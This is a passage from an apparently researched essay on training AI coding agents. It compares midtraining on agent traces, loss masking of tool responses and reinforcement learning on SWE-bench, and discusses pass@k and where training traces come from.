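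The researchers suggest that tool responses are often long and noisy, and that predicting them may use capacity the model needs for its own actions. Tool responses can also dominate the loss. For example, an agent might write a 30-token command to open a file and get back 2,000 tokens of code. If the average loss is 0.5 per token in both, the command contributes 15 to the total and the file contributes 1,000. Much of the file may also be impossible to predict, because the agent opened it to find out what it contained.

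Still, a ten-point drop is surprisingly large when traces were a small part of the mixture. The drop comes from one pair of runs, and Singhal and colleagues say only that the method did not work "out of the box".

Other developers do train on tool responses. Singhal and colleagues name Meta's Code World Model and *daVinci-Dev* as examples. The best *daVinci-Dev* model solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified, so a model trained this way can still perform well. But that score does not isolate the effect of training on tool responses, and the model also differed from NVIDIA's in size, data and fine-tuning.

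*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports gains from training a model to predict what the environment does next. The model tries its own actions at points along an expert's trace and learns to predict the states that follow, so its predictions cover the consequences of choices it might make, including bad ones. It learns to imitate the expert afterwards, so the two objectives don't compete in the same loss. Youtu-LLM's developers use a more selective method, borrowed from Code World Model. They train on records of how a program's variables change as it runs, where each value follows from code the model can see.

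NVIDIA's mixture also fits this pattern. It masks the responses in agent traces but includes system logs, in which the model reads 120 lines and predicts the next 16. It also includes the file histories, whose final text is fully determined by what comes before. So the useful question may be which responses to predict. A test result that follows from an edit teaches the model something about editing, while the contents of an unread file mostly teach it to guess. Weighting the two differently, with m_t between 0 and 1, would be a straightforward experiment.

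The results from video differ for a related reason. Dreamer 4 and DreamZero both benefited from predicting future frames because a camera image usually changes little between frames, and the change depends closely on the action.

### Changing the objective

A developer could test the objective explanation by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one on successful traces and the other by RL. Chu, Zhai and colleagues made a similar comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), using an arithmetic card game and a street navigation task. When they changed the rules after training, the models trained by RL performed much better than those trained on examples. But they also found that supervised training helped the model produce answers in a usable form, and that without this RL had few usable answers to learn from. Both tasks are far simpler than repairing software.

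Software is a harder case because the reward comes late. An agent may take a hundred steps before a program runs the final tests, and it then has to learn which steps were good from a single pass or fail. Yang and colleagues report that RL often becomes unstable when agents' attempts exceed a few dozen steps, and that agents trained from a general-purpose model tend to misuse tools or repeat the same actions forever. Those failures resemble the ones in Karpathy's account of Universe, though here the network has already learned from text.

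The Kimi-Dev team therefore used RL on a simpler task. The program gave the model the relevant files, the model wrote one edit, and the reward was 1 if the edit passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The method compares several attempts at the same problem and changes the probability of each attempt roughly in proportion to

r_i − r̄

where r_i is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average. If three of ten attempts succeed, the successes count for 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the failures for −0.3. If all ten fail, every attempt counts for 0 and the model learns nothing. The researchers accordingly left out any problem that the model had failed 16 times in a row, and brought such problems back later if training had put them within reach.

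They saved the model at four stages: the original, after midtraining, after supervised training on long chains of reasoning, and after RL. They then fine-tuned each version on between 0 and 5,016 of Claude's traces and tested it as an agent. The RL version did best with nearly every number of traces. With 100 traces (about 8 million tokens), it matched the original model's best score, which took all 5,016 traces (about 400 million tokens).

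However, most of this advantage did not depend on RL. The midtrained model did worse than the RL model with very few traces, but about as well once both had 200. Much of the advantage came from the earlier training to predict code changes and synthetic reasoning.

The evidence on how well RL transfers is mixed. Before fine-tuning on any traces, the RL model did worse as an agent than the model from the previous training stage, and the researchers suspect it had adapted too closely to the one-edit format. After fine-tuning on 200 traces, the earlier model's score dropped sharply, but the RL model's did not. After fine-tuning on all the traces, the RL model kept solving new problems beyond 70 turns, while the original model gained little after about 50.

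The team also separated first fixes from later corrections. Over three runs of the benchmark, the original model wrote a correct fix before rerunning any tests 484 times, and the RL model did so 605 times. Testing and revising then added 94 successes for the original and 113 for the RL model. So the extra training added 121 correct first fixes but only 19 successful corrections. Another language model marked where each stage ended, so these counts are approximate. They suggest that most of the improvement came from fixing bugs correctly before retesting, and much less from recovering from mistakes.

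These results don't directly compare traces with RL as ways to train an agent, because all four models learned to act from Claude's traces. Yang and colleagues show that RL on single edits can make later imitation more efficient. But too much imitation may limit how much a model later gains from RL. Singhal and colleagues cite several studies, and their own experience, in which very long supervised fine-tuning had this effect. They ran RL themselves for only 20 steps, too few to measure a gain. Neither model improved, and the midtrained model kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified.

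### New abilities or better odds

Researchers dispute what RL adds when it does help. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained by RL did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts their starting models caught up and often overtook them. This evidence suggests that RL mostly raised the probability of solutions the starting model could already find.

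The measure behind this argument is *pass@k*, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 30% on average and the second solves 50%. With eight attempts, the first solves 1 − 0.7^8 = 94% of problems at least once, while the second still solves 50%. A training method that turned the first model into the second could therefore look like an improvement on any test that allows only one attempt.

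Kimi-Dev dropped some problems from RL training and later restored them, and some problems that the model had failed 16 times became solvable. RL may have only raised a small chance of success that the model already had, rather than created a new ability, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

The same caution applies to midtraining, because greater reliability alone can raise pass@k. If a model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt rises from 0.3 to 0.4, pass@3 rises from 66% to 78%, although the model could already solve all of them. Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining on 500 billion tokens improved pass@3 as well as the first-attempt score, and concluded that midtraining extends what the model can solve. *Youtu-LLM* reports that its agent stage raised pass@8 on SWE-bench Verified from 26.2% to 33.4%. Greater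 reliability could produce similar gains, so to show a new ability, researchers would need to allow many more attempts and find problems that the earlier model still failed.

Reliability matters a great deal for an agent, whether or not RL teaches new solutions. A programmer can often run the tests and try again, but someone who asks an agent to send an email or delete a file may get only one attempt. The dispute matters more for understanding where good actions come from. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the model must already have gained the ability to produce them through prediction.

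### Who wrote the traces

The traces in these studies came mainly from language models, including GLM-5.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers had already trained them with RL, so the same caution applies as with Gato. NVIDIA's researchers also removed unfinished traces, repetitive loops and cases where the agent had looked up the solution, so the data reflected human judgements about good work. The gains from traces are therefore good evidence that ordinary text lacks something agents need, but they do little to show that prediction could have supplied it without RL at some stage.

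Traces written by people would be a better test, but they are rare because, according to *daVinci-Dev*, high-quality traces by human experts are expensive to collect. The closest substitute is the paper's own dataset, for which the researchers rebuilt about 10 million pull requests as sequences that resemble an agent's work. Each sequence contains the issue, if there is one, then the full text of the relevant files, then the edits in the order the developer made them. A language model wrote a summary of the whole change and replaced uninformative commit messages with descriptions of what each edit did. This produced 68.6 billion tokens, to which the researchers added 3.1 billion tokens of real agent runs, including failed ones.

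Human developers made the edits in these sequences, but the researchers reconstructed the search for files by looking up which ones the finished change had modified. The record therefore never includes opening a wrong file. It also contains no test results and omits any attempt the developer abandoned before committing it.

Training on such records can cause self-delusion, because the model could learn that any file it opens must contain the bug. The real agent runs may correct this, since they include failed searches and failed edits, but they make up less than 5% of the data.

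With this mixture and later fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 58.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 32-billion-parameter version reached 56.1%. Both started from Qwen2.5 models, as Kimi-Dev did, but used less than half as much midtraining. Reordering records of human work to resemble an agent's may therefore be an efficient way to use them, but the final scores also reflect the agent runs and the fine-tuning.

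The 100 billion tokens in NVIDIA's version without traces included human records such as issues, code reviews, successive edits and build logs. This version added only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified after full fine-tuning. Each kind of document captures part of the work, but the log of a failed build and the edit it prompted are usually stored in different places. A recording of a programmer's screen and terminal would keep them together. Companies such as Standard Intelligence already collect screen recordings on a large scale, so it now looks feasible to compare human traces with model-written ones, using the same tasks and the same number of tokens.
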